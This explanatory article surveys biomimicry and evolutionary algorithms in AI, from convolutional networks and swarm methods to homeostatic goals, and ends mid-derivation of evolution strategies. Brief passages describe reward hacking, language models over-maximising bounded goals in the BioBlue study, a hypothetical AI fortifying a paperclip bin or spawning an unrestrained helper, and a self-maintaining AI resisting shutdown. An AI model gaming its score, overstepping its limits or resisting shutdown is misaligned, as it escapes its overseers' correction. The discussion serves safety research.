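# Biomimicry and evolutionary algorithms in AI: what they offer and what they mean for safety

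## What does it mean to design AI by copying biology?

Biomimicry means designing a technology by copying a structure, mechanism or process from living things. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have done this since the early days of electronic computers. Some copy a product of evolution, such as the layers of cells through which animals see, or the scent trails ants use to settle on a short route to food. Others copy evolution itself by writing evolutionary algorithms, programs that generate many candidate designs, keep the ones that do well, alter those and repeat.

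Vision is the standard example of a copied product. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to bars of light tilted at particular angles. Later stages of the visual system combine these fragments into shapes and objects. Engineers built a similar hierarchy into early artificial networks, and today's image-recognition systems inherited it, as Solé and Seoane (2022) recount in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*. Other resemblances arose without anyone designing them. After researchers trained some of these systems to recognise objects, they found individual units whose activity tracked that of neurons in people doing the same task. Solé and Seoane attribute such cases to convergence, in which similar problems lead to similar solutions, much as camera-like eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates.

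Engineers who copy something evolution produced start from an existing design and can identify which part came from nature. If they copy the process of evolution instead, they supply a way of scoring designs and get back a design that no person drew. The two approaches can be combined, as when an evolutionary algorithm designs a brain-like network.

### What evolution needs

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. Offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity), so parents who do better than average tend to have offspring who do too. While all three conditions hold, the population changes over time. Philosophers still argue over the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in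 *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited and offers two replacements.

The list includes neither genes nor cells. Lewontin, a geneticist, pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance, and that individuals need not compete for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth and one divides faster, selection is already occurring. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved with only an enzyme and raw materials present. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute, so the mutant's reproductive advantage depended on the environment.

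Unlike RNA, chain messages are not molecules of life, but they evolve too. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed thousands of texts that Facebook users copied and pasted into their own status updates between 2009 and 2011, before the site had a share button. One text began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and included a request that readers post it for the rest of the day. About 89% of its copies were exact, and the other 11% introduced variation by changing the text. These changes could be inherited. Some users replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours", and the people who copied from them passed on the new wording.

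Wording was also linked to how often people copied a message. In 144 of the texts, some versions included a taunt that most readers wouldn't repost the message but a worthy few would. Those versions averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. Messages also adapted to their surroundings. Versions of the health-care text that attacked government involvement spread mainly among conservatives, to whom the original had little appeal.

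The parallel with biology is inexact. People often edited the messages on purpose, whereas biological mutation is undirected. Most edits also seem to have had no effect on how often a message was copied, because a simple model in which readers copy every version at the same rate fits most of the texts well. Selection was therefore only one influence on which versions became common. But the three conditions held for strings of text, and a computer program is also a string of text.

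### The vocabulary

Evolutionary algorithms borrow terms from genetics. Suppose an engineer wants good settings for the pumps, heaters and coolers of a chemical plant, an example from Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*. The algorithm might store each candidate set of settings as a string of ones and zeros. This string is the genotype, the information that the algorithm copies and alters. The phenotype is what the string describes, here a plant with particular temperatures and a particular energy bill. The population is all the candidates that exist at one time.

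In biology, fitness is an organism's success at surviving and reproducing. In an algorithm, it is usually a number calculated by a fitness function, and it determines which candidates the algorithm keeps and copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) compares this process to horse breeding, where breeders choose which animals to mate in the hope of enhancing some trait. Unlike a breeder, the engineer writes the preference down once and a machine applies it thousands of times.

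The result then depends heavily on how the engineer wrote the fitness function. If the chemical plant's function rewards only low energy use, the winning design may be a plant that is switched off. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is called reward hacking.

The remaining terms come from AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. In the original version, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a unit switched on only if the total passed a threshold. Training adjusts the weights, which hold what the network has learned. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An agent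 is an AI system that can act as well as answer, for instance by running programs, editing files or sending messages. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

Two more terms concern safety. Alignment is the match between what an AI system tends to do and what people want from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines its opposite, misalignment, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which may make it hard for human operators to verify that supervision.

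### Slopes and scores

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by evolution. Gradient descent starts by measuring the network's error. It then uses calculus to work out, for each weight, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats.

Suppose a toy network has a single weight, *w*, and an error of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the error is 4, and the slope, 2(*w* − 3), is also 4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts 0.1 × 4 from the weight, giving a new weight of 4.6 and an error of 2.56. Another step brings the weight closer to 3, where the error is zero.

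An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, so it never computes the slope and can work even when the formula behind the score is unknown. Starting from the same place, it might try two random variants, 5.3 and 4.7, and measure errors of 5.29 and 2.89. It would then discard the first and breed from the second.

On a problem like this, gradient descent works better, and its advantage tends to grow with the size of the network. One gradient calculation gives a separate slope for each of a billion weights, while testing one candidate may give only a single number. Alan Turing (1950), in an essay on whether machines can think, described the same limit in teaching. He wrote that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given.

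But gradient descent needs adjustable numbers and an error that changes smoothly as they change. A network's weights meet that requirement, but the number of layers does not, because it can change only in whole steps. Source code does not meet it either, since a working program may fail to run after a single bracket is deleted. Such cases are common in practical engineering, and Bäck and colleagues list several, including measures that are noisy, shift over time or exist only as the output of a simulation.

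An evolutionary algorithm can search for programs, circuits, network layouts and the written instructions people give to language models, provided someone can vary a candidate and score the result. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs, can also use a score that has no formula, by estimating from many scored attempts which changes would raise it. But it usually still adjusts a set of weights.

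When every candidate scores zero, an evolutionary algorithm has no basis for selecting some over others. For example, a password checker that answers only "right" or "wrong" doesn't show whether a guess was close, so an evolutionary algorithm does no better than random guessing. Either method can also get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but far from the best. A varied population makes this less likely by exploring several regions at once, but doesn't rule it out.

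### From Turing to models that write code

Turing's essay also contains an early proposal for evolving AI. Turing thought programming an adult mind would be too laborious and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would have to try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. Turing hoped it would be faster than evolution, partly because the experimenter need not rely on random mutations and, after tracing the cause of a weakness, could probably think of a change to fix it.

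Working versions came from people who were mostly unaware of one another. There were scattered experiments in the late 1950s, and then three schools formed. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, dates their founding work to 1964 and 1965 for two of them and 1975 for the third. They wanted different things:

| School | Founders | Original aim | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, in Berlin | Solving hard engineering problems, mainly by experiment | Lists of numbers |
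| Evolutionary programming | Lawrence Fogel, in the United States | Creating artificial intelligence | Simple abstract machines that predict the next symbol in a sequence |
| Genetic algorithms | John Holland, in the United States | A general model of how systems adapt | Strings of ones and zeros, with parts from two parents combined |

Bäck and colleagues, including Schwefel, report that the field stayed obscure for almost three decades. They mainly blame weak computers, but also some shortcomings in the early methods. The schools remained isolated from each other until a series of meetings in the early 1990s.

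A smaller tradition uses no fitness function. Its programs copy themselves inside a computer, and the ones that copy successfully become common. The first such system, called Darwin, ran at Bell Labs in 1961, according to *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Researchers have mostly used these systems to study evolution itself, while engineers have preferred methods that let them set the goal.

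In the early 1990s the computer scientist John Koza established another branch, genetic programming, in which the candidates are computer programs and the algorithm scores them by running them. This is appealing because a program can in principle describe any procedure, but random changes to code seldom improve it and often break it. Over the following decades, gradient descent came to dominate AI, with ever larger networks and more data.

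Language models revived the older idea in the 2020s. A model trained on a large amount of human code can propose edits that usually run and are often sensible, and an evolutionary algorithm can test them and keep the best. Because the mutations are no longer blind, the method is closer to Turing's experimenter than to nature, though a machine now fills the experimenter's role.

Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. How much that ignorance matters may depend on who controls the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems spread by their own success in an open environment. *Why AI Is Not About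 to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a sceptical reply, accepts much the same distinction and uses it to argue that selection alone need not make AI selfish or dangerous. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), but they disagree about how close it is.

The first question about these methods is whether copying biology yields designs that people would not otherwise have found, and what resources that takes. The second is whether people can still predict what the methods produce and correct it when it goes wrong.

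## What has AI gained by copying brains and organisms?

Computer vision is the clearest case of AI gaining from biology. Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel sorted the angle-sensitive cells in the visual cortex of cats into two types. A simple cell fires only if a bar of light at its preferred angle falls on a certain spot, while a complex cell still fires if the bar shifts slightly. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell pools signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different spots.

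Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this arrangement into a program, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Its S-cells (named after simple cells) each detected one small pattern in one patch of an image. Its C-cells (named after complex cells) switched on if any of several neighbouring S-cells detected the pattern. Fukushima stacked these layers in pairs, so later cells responded to combinations of the patterns earlier cells had detected. The program could recognise a handwritten digit that had moved or changed shape a little.

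All the S-cells that checked for a given pattern used identical weights, so after learning a pattern in one corner of the image, the program could find it anywhere. This feature had no counterpart in the cat's brain, since real neurons have no known way of copying their connection strengths to one another.

Fukushima's training rule strengthened whichever cells responded most, without measuring mistakes on the final task. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the layers and the shared weights but trained the weights by gradient descent. They computed the slopes with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed. Their network for reading handwritten postcodes had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to learn, because many connections shared the same weight. It misread 5% of the test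 digits. Researchers call such networks convolutional. In 2012 a much larger one, AlexNet, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and much of the field switched to deep networks.

In 2020, Google researchers in effect tested how much the borrowed structure matters. They cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network that was designed for text and borrows very little from the visual cortex. It did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. The convolutional design, taken from the cat's visual cortex, seems to have substituted for data, so it was most valuable when data was scarce.

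### Reward and dopamine

With learning from reward, ideas travelled in both directions. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from events only to the extent that the events surprise them. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to chains of events, and in 1988 Sutton published a general method, temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate, *V*, of the reward that will follow from each situation. After every step it calculates a prediction error:

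error = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received and γ is a number, usually slightly below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves *V*(now) part of the way towards the value that would make the error zero.

Suppose a light comes on, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and γ is 1 for simplicity. At first *V*(light) is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the program corrects half the error each time, *V*(light) becomes 0.5, then 0.75, and the error at the juice shrinks toward 0. Eventually the light produces the error instead, because it raises the expected reward from about 0 to about 1. If the juice then fails to come, the error is about −1.

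The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz had seen the same three patterns in recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. The neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After training, they instead fired at the signal that predicted juice, and they fell briefly silent when the expected juice did not arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that these patterns matched the algorithm's, and an algorithm that began in animal psychology became a leading theory of what dopamine does.

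Temporal-difference learning was also useful in engineering. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon used it to learn by playing against itself, and came close to the level of the best human players. A second exchange between AI and neuroscience began in 2017, when researchers at DeepMind improved game-playing systems by having them predict a spread of possible rewards instead of an average. Three years later, they and neuroscientists at Harvard reported a similar spread in mouse dopamine cells, some of which respond as if they expected a large reward and others a small one.

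### Ants and flocks

Argentine ants that can choose between two bridges to food soon crowd onto the shorter one. Each ant leaves a scent, pheromone, as it walks, and others tend to follow the stronger trail. Ants on the short bridge get back sooner, so its trail builds up faster. In the early 1990s Marco Dorigo turned this into ant colony optimisation, a method for finding short routes through a network. After each round, the program updates the pheromone τ on every link:

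τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + the sum of *Q*/*L* over all ants that used the link

In the first term, a fraction ρ of the old pheromone evaporates. In the second term, *L* is the length of an ant's whole route and *Q* is a constant, so shorter routes receive more pheromone.

Suppose two routes have lengths 10 and 20, and each starts with 50 units of pheromone. Half the pheromone evaporates each round (ρ = 0.5), and each ant deposits *Q* divided by the route's length. With *Q* = 10, that is 1 unit on the short route or 0.5 on the long one. The trails start equal, so the first 100 ants split evenly. The short route then has 25 + 50 = 75 units and the long one has 25 + 25 = 50. If ants choose in proportion to pheromone, 60 of the next 100 take the short route, and the totals become 97.5 and 45. The short route's share of the traffic rises to 68% in the third round and about 75% in the fourth. Evaporation matters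 because it weakens the trail on a poor route that many ants happened to take early on.

Dorigo's artificial ants differ considerably from real ones. They remember where they have been, lay pheromone only after finishing a route, and usually consider the distance to the next stop as well as the scent. Engineers have used the method to plan delivery rounds and to direct traffic in telephone and computer networks. Specialised mathematical methods are still better at the textbook problem of finding the shortest tour of many cities.

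Particle swarm optimisation began as a simulation of flocking birds. James Kennedy, a social psychologist, and Russell Eberhart, an electrical engineer, published it in 1995. Each "particle" is a candidate solution that moves through the space of possibilities. Its next step combines some of its current velocity, a pull towards the best place it has found, and a pull towards the best place any particle has found. Say a particle at position 2 has velocity 1, its own best is at 4 and the swarm's best is at 10. If it keeps half its velocity and the two pulls have strengths 0.5 and 0.25, its new velocity is 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5, and it moves to 5.5. The program draws the strengths of the pulls at random each time, which keeps the swarm exploring. Kennedy and Eberhart had started with rules that made the particles look more like birds, including one for matching their neighbours' speed. They removed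 these rules after finding that the search worked as well without them.

### New animals, old methods

The success of search methods modelled on ants and flocks encouraged imitators. Over the following two decades, researchers published methods named after wolves, bats, fireflies, whales and many other things, often claiming that they beat all earlier ones. In 2015 the operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen attacked the trend in an essay on what these metaphors concealed. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017), which Sörensen co-wrote, accepts that metaphors inspired some useful early methods. But it says of the newer work that "it is not science", and objects that a metaphor cannot justify a design choice.

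Later critics argued that some individual methods repeat older ones. *Metaheuristics "In the Large"* (2020) relates an argument that harmony search, which takes its vocabulary from improvising musicians, is a simple variant of the evolution strategies of the 1960s. In 2020, Dorigo and two colleagues found that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms contain only ideas from particle swarm optimisation under new names. Lones (2019), in *Mitigating Metaphors*, blames part of the confusion on vocabulary. If a paper describes wolves encircling prey, readers have to translate that into ordinary search terms before they notice that the step is familiar.

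Some methods also looked better than they were. Standard test problems often have their best answer exactly in the middle of the search space, so a method that drifts towards the middle can score well on them without being good at searching. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023) reports this bias in 47 of the 90 methods tested, which were published between 1987 and 2022. The salp swarm algorithm, named after a jelly-like sea animal that forms chains, had mathematical errors in its original description. Researchers corrected them, but the corrected version did no better than simple, well-known methods, and *Salp Swarm Optimization* (2021) recommends abandoning the algorithm.

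A method named after an animal could still be a real advance. But checking one method closely takes a long time, and publishing incentives favour new names, because a paper that "beats the competition" is easier to publish than one that explains why a method works. By 2024, two leading journals in the field strongly discouraged metaphor-based submissions, as *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024) notes.

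### Spiking chips and worm-sized networks

Other researchers have tried to copy nervous systems more faithfully. Most artificial networks pass numbers between all their units at every step, whereas real neurons mostly stay silent and send brief pulses, called spikes. Spiking networks imitate this, and neuromorphic chips are built to run them. The chips store weights next to the units that use them and do little work for silent units, which should save energy.

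Neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain, can save time and energy on small tasks. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) compares Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 with a small graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. Both ran spiking networks that recognise spoken words. Loihi 2 was up to 10 times faster and used up to 200 times less energy per recording, with almost no loss of accuracy.

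But the GPU was also running a spiking network, which GPUs do inefficiently. When it processed one recording at a time, it spent much of its time starting three small programs for every simulated time step. Processing many recordings together cut its energy use per recording by a factor of up to 20, though each answer took longer. If both maximum figures applied to the same network, the chip's 200-fold advantage would shrink to about tenfold. The chip is therefore better suited to a device that must respond immediately to a single voice than to a data centre that can group thousands of requests. The experiment did not compare the chip with a GPU running a conventional network designed for it.

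Language models are a harder test. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports up to three times the speed and half the energy of a transformer on a small GPU. The researchers used a model with 370 million weights, very small by current standards, and redesigned it to avoid the large multiplications that transformers depend on. They estimated the single-chip figures by running one of the model's 24 blocks, but measured power directly on a 32-chip system.

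A larger project, SpikingBrain, came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its developers reported that a model with 7 billion weights began answering more than 100 times faster than a standard one when given 4 million tokens (word fragments) of input. However, they ran it on GPUs, and the speedup came mainly from a method of relating distant parts of a text that needs less computation and doesn't depend on spikes.

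Researchers have also borrowed ideas from small nervous systems. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped their connections. In 2020 researchers in Austria and the United States used this layout as a guide for a network that kept a car in its lane. A conventional convolutional network processed the camera image, and 19 worm-inspired units with 253 connections steered the car. The result showed that a controller this small can work, and its size made it easier to inspect. Some of the same researchers founded Liquid AI, whose 2025 LFM2 language models run up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as others of similar size. Those models consist mostly of short convolutions with some transformer-style layers, and they use almost nothing from the worm's nervous system.

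### How much biology is enough?

The main methods behind today's AI support the case against close imitation. In backpropagation, error signals must travel backwards through the same connections, at the same strengths, as the forward signals. Connections between real neurons mostly run one way, and researchers still disagree about whether the brain does anything equivalent. The transformer, introduced in 2017 to make translation software faster to train, is now the basis of nearly all large language models. It relates every word in a passage to the others in parallel, while a listener hears one word at a time.

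Solé and Seoane leave open whether transformers depart from the principles of nervous systems, since both process information in stages. Networks trained to predict language also predict some of the brain activity that scanners record while people do language tasks. These similarities interest neuroscientists, but engineers did not need to copy the brain to produce them.

The best defence of biomimicry is the modest claim that biology supplies hypotheses and researchers use experiments to decide which parts to keep. Experiments supported keeping Fukushima's layers but not the original training rule. Kennedy and Eberhart found out which features of a flock their search algorithm didn't need.

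Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that a full list of the human brain's connections might take 10¹⁵ bits (about 125,000 gigabytes), while the genome holds only about one gigabyte. The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring a brain. A recent hypothesis is that this "genomic bottleneck" favours solutions that work in many situations over ones that fit only one. Researchers have tested the idea by having a small network generate the weights of a larger one. The larger networks performed well before any further training, which suggests that the small networks had encoded something general.

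### Goals with an upper limit

Several groups now look to biology for ways to make AI safer. One proposal concerns how to structure an AI system's goals. Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. Animals can get too much of what they need, such as warmth, food and salt, and they survive by keeping each within a range, which biologists call homeostasis.

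Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put it in mathematical form to explain animal behaviour. Each need *i* has a current level *hᵢ* and a target *hᵢ**. The distance of all the levels from their targets is the animal's drive, *D*, and reward is any reduction in drive. In a simple version, used in some of the experiments of *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), drive is the sum of the squared gaps:

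*D* = Σ(*hᵢ** − *hᵢ*)²  reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose an agent has energy 70 and a target of 100, and each meal adds 10. The first meal cuts the drive from 900 to 400, for a reward of 500. The second meal brings a reward of 300 and the third 100. A fourth would take energy to 110, for a reward of −100, so the agent stops. An agent rewarded for total energy would get 10 for every meal and have no reason to stop. Squaring the distance from each target also favours balance between needs. If the first agent, still at energy 70, had water at 95, a drink of 10 would move water from 5 below its target to 5 above and bring no reward, so the agent would eat first.

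Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximizes its reward under this scheme also minimizes its total deviation, if it values early rewards more than late ones. Without that condition, total reward depends only on the agent's starting and final states, so a period of starvation would not reduce it as long as the agent recovered.

Simulations give the idea some support. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) tested agents that had to keep replenishing several resources, which were found in different places on a grid. Agents with a separate learning module for each need learned faster than those with a single module for everything, and they coped better with disturbances they had not met in training.

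*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports on agents that could share food. In one environment, a partner was trapped at the left end of a short corridor, food lay at the right, and the episode ended if either agent's energy fell too low. Agents that could only observe the partner's energy did not learn to help. Other agents, designed so that their own energy dropped when the partner's did, learned to carry food across and hand it over. These worlds are very simple, and the researchers decided whose distress would affect an agent.

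### Can language models stop at enough?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can follow goals of this kind by giving two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, four tasks in plain text. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received the current levels and its reward, then chose how much to consume or harvest.

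| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Harvest from a stock that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little, often in pointless cycles; Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Little; both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Models pushed one quantity far above its target, or neglected one |
| Collect two goods, each worth less the more one has | Models collected one good and ignored the other |

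The two-target task produced the most extreme failure. Both quantities had a target of 100 and drifted by a few units at random. The model could raise them but not lower them, so it should have waited after an overshoot. In one run, GPT-4o mini did this for a few steps, but from step 31 it added 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25. With a few interruptions, the additions kept growing and reached 325 units per step by step 99. The second quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the first was off by 3. In the task with two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku once ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. An explicit instruction to balance the goods helped but did not prevent such failures.

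The models often did well for dozens of steps before the problem appeared, so a short test would have missed it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including that the models may continue the pattern of their own recent answers, or that training may have left them with a habit of maximising. They propose training on rewards that level off or fall after a certain point, but have not tested this.

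The study reports no overall scores, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones may do better. The study also measured how models respond to a limited goal described in a prompt. A model trained from the start on limited goals might behave better or worse.

Even a well-trained system could cause trouble while pursuing a limited goal. An AI that must keep exactly 100 paperclips in a bin might build a fortress around it so nobody takes one, or create a helper program that lacks the AI's own restraints. Adding other needs, such as a limit on resources used, makes the system less likely to choose such plans, but only if the designers included the right ones.

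Copying homeostasis too fully might even make AI less safe. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, argues that machines will not have the basic intelligence of living things until they act to maintain themselves. This is a coherent route to more lifelike AI, but it looks risky for oversight, since a system that aims to keep itself running has a reason to resist being switched off. A target range for paperclips has the same mathematical form as a target range for staying alive, so much of the safety depends on which quantities the designers choose to regulate.

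### Artificial immune systems

Computer security, like the immune system, has to deal with threats it has never met before. In 1994 the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues copied how the body screens T cells, a type of immune cell. The body makes T cells with many different receptors and destroys most of those that react to its own tissue. The remaining cells circulate and respond to anything they recognise, which is likely to be foreign.

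The software version, negative selection, generates detectors at random and discards any that match normal activity. Suppose normal activity consists of the patterns 0010, 0011 and 0111, and a detector matches a pattern if they agree in three neighbouring positions. The detector 1011 shares its last three digits with 0011, so the program discards it. The detector 1100 matches none of the normal patterns, so the program keeps it. If 1101 later appears, it shares its first three digits with 1100 and sets off an alarm, even though nobody had described that attack in advance.

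Forrest's group later monitored the sequences of requests that programs make to an operating system, and found that several known break-ins produced sequences absent from normal use. But covering everything abnormal in realistic network traffic can require an unmanageable number of detectors, and in later comparisons standard statistical methods often detected anomalies as well or better. Harmless changes can also trigger detection, since a program that has just been updated may look as abnormal as one under attack. An artificial immune system for monitoring AI agents would have the same problem, because their normal behaviour changes with every task. Experiments support using the approach to detect intrusions in conventional software, but using it to oversee advanced AI remains a proposal.

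### Learning safety from the brain

Mineault and colleagues collected eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. They include copying how the senses handle unfamiliar input, training AI on recordings of brain activity, working out what the brain treats as a reward, and simulating whole brains. Many of the ideas, which the researchers call embryonic, existed only in blog posts, white papers and short talks.

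Robust vision has the most experimental support. Changes to an image that people hardly notice can cause a network to label a panda as a gibbon. In several experiments, researchers made networks more resistant to altered images by training them partly to match recordings from animal brains. One network's accuracy on noisy images rose by 22.5% when it was trained with the responses of about 8,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Another group replaced the first stage of a standard network with a model of the macaque's visual cortex, which raised its accuracy under strong adversarial attack by 37.1%.

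Most of these comparisons were with networks that had no defences. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data. Mineault and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation, using a robust "teacher" network in place of the brain and training "student" networks to learn from it. With the smallest training set, an ordinary student got 45% of attacked examples right. Matching the teacher's internal activity raised this to 62%, while adversarial training raised it to 68%. Combining them added at most another percentage point. Real brain recordings are always noisy, and when noise was added to the measurements of the teacher's activity, the benefit of matching it shrank and eventually vanished. Brain data can therefore help, but adversarial training, which is cheaper and not based on biology, currently helps more.

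Tools for looking inside networks also have practical support, though they copy the methods of neuroscience more than the brain itself. Neuroscientists learn what a cell does by recording when it fires and by silencing it. AI researchers do the same with artificial units, and have the advantage of being able to record every unit and repeat the experiment exactly.

The more ambitious proposals are further off. Mineault and colleagues estimate that it would take 3 hours of recording to model how a neuron in the macaque's first visual area responds to natural images, and 26 hours for one in a later area. Recording that much is feasible for parts of an animal's vision, but simulating a person is still a long way off. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador proposes training AI in movement and perception before language, the order in which animals evolved these abilities. This "evolutionary curriculum"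 would use gradient descent instead of selection. Zador hopes that such systems would make mistakes people could anticipate, but nobody has yet built one large enough to test this.

An obvious objection to all these proposals is that people have brains and still lie, fight and go to war. Mineault and colleagues accept this, and add that copying an admirable person would not solve the problem, since even identical twins can turn out very differently. They propose copying only useful features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leaving out aggression and bias.

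That works well for vision, where researchers can copy one stage, attack it and measure the result. Social abilities are harder to separate, because cooperation depends partly on working out what others know and want, and successful lying depends on the same skill. An AI system that gained this skill from brain data could become better at both cooperating and deceiving, so developers would need to test it for both.

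## How do evolutionary algorithms work, and can they train large neural networks?

Researchers often demonstrate evolutionary algorithms on a toy problem, OneMax, where the aim is to find the string of bits (ones and zeros) with the most ones. The answer is obviously all ones, but the algorithm receives only a score for each string it tries.

### A genetic algorithm by hand

A genetic algorithm might work with a population of four eight-bit strings. It first initialises the population by drawing strings at random, say 01001010, 11000110, 00110101 and 00010000. It then evaluates each string by counting its ones, which gives scores of 3, 4, 4 and 1.

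Next, the algorithm selects parents. A common rule is to draw two strings at random and keep the better one, repeating until there are enough parents. Suppose this produces two couples, 11000110 with 00110101 and 01001010 with 11000110. The weakest string has no offspring, and one of the best, 11000110, is in both couples.

The algorithm recombines each couple by cutting both strings at the same random point and swapping the ends. Cutting the first couple after the second bit gives 11110101 and 00000110, so one child inherits most of the ones. The algorithm then mutates the children by flipping each bit with a probability of one in eight. Finally the children replace their parents, and the cycle starts again with evaluation. Two full generations might look like this:

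| Generation | Parents | Cut after bit | Recombined | Mutated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11000110, 00110101 | 2 | 11110101 | 11110101 | 6 |
| 1 | same | 2 | 00000110 | 10000110 | 3 |
| 1 | 01001010, 11000110 | 5 | 01001110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| 1 | same | 5 | 11000010 | 10000010 | 2 |
| 2 | 11110101, 01101110 | 4 | 11111110 | 11111110 | 7 |
| 2 | same | 4 | 01100101 | 01101101 | 5 |
| 2 | 11110101, 10000110 | 5 | 11110110 | 01110110 | 5 |
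| 2 | same | 5 | 10000101 | 10010101 | 4 |

The average score rises from 3 to 4 and then to 5.25, even though two of the mutations were harmful. The best string now needs only a 1 in its last position. Another member of the population, 01101101, ends in 1, and crossing the two after the seventh bit would complete the solution. Replacing every parent can discard the best string found so far, so many versions of the algorithm copy it unchanged into the next generation.

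The simplest evolutionary algorithm has no recombination and a population of one. It copies a string of *n* bits, flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. Mathematicians have worked out how long this takes on OneMax. When *i* bits are still wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least *i*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most *en*/*i* tries. Adding up the waits gives:

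expected tries ≤ *en*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

The number of tries grows roughly as *en* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of bits. For 100 bits, the search takes about 1,410 tries, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible strings. It is this fast because every correct bit raises the score.

### Estimating a slope from scores

Evolution strategies work on lists of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Rechenberg's first version compared one parent with one mutated child and kept the better one. The version now common for neural networks combines all the children, good and bad, into a single update to the weights.

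Call the weights θ and the score *f*. Each child is θ + σε, where ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. The algorithm tries to raise the children's average score:

*J*(θ) = E[*f*(θ + σε)]

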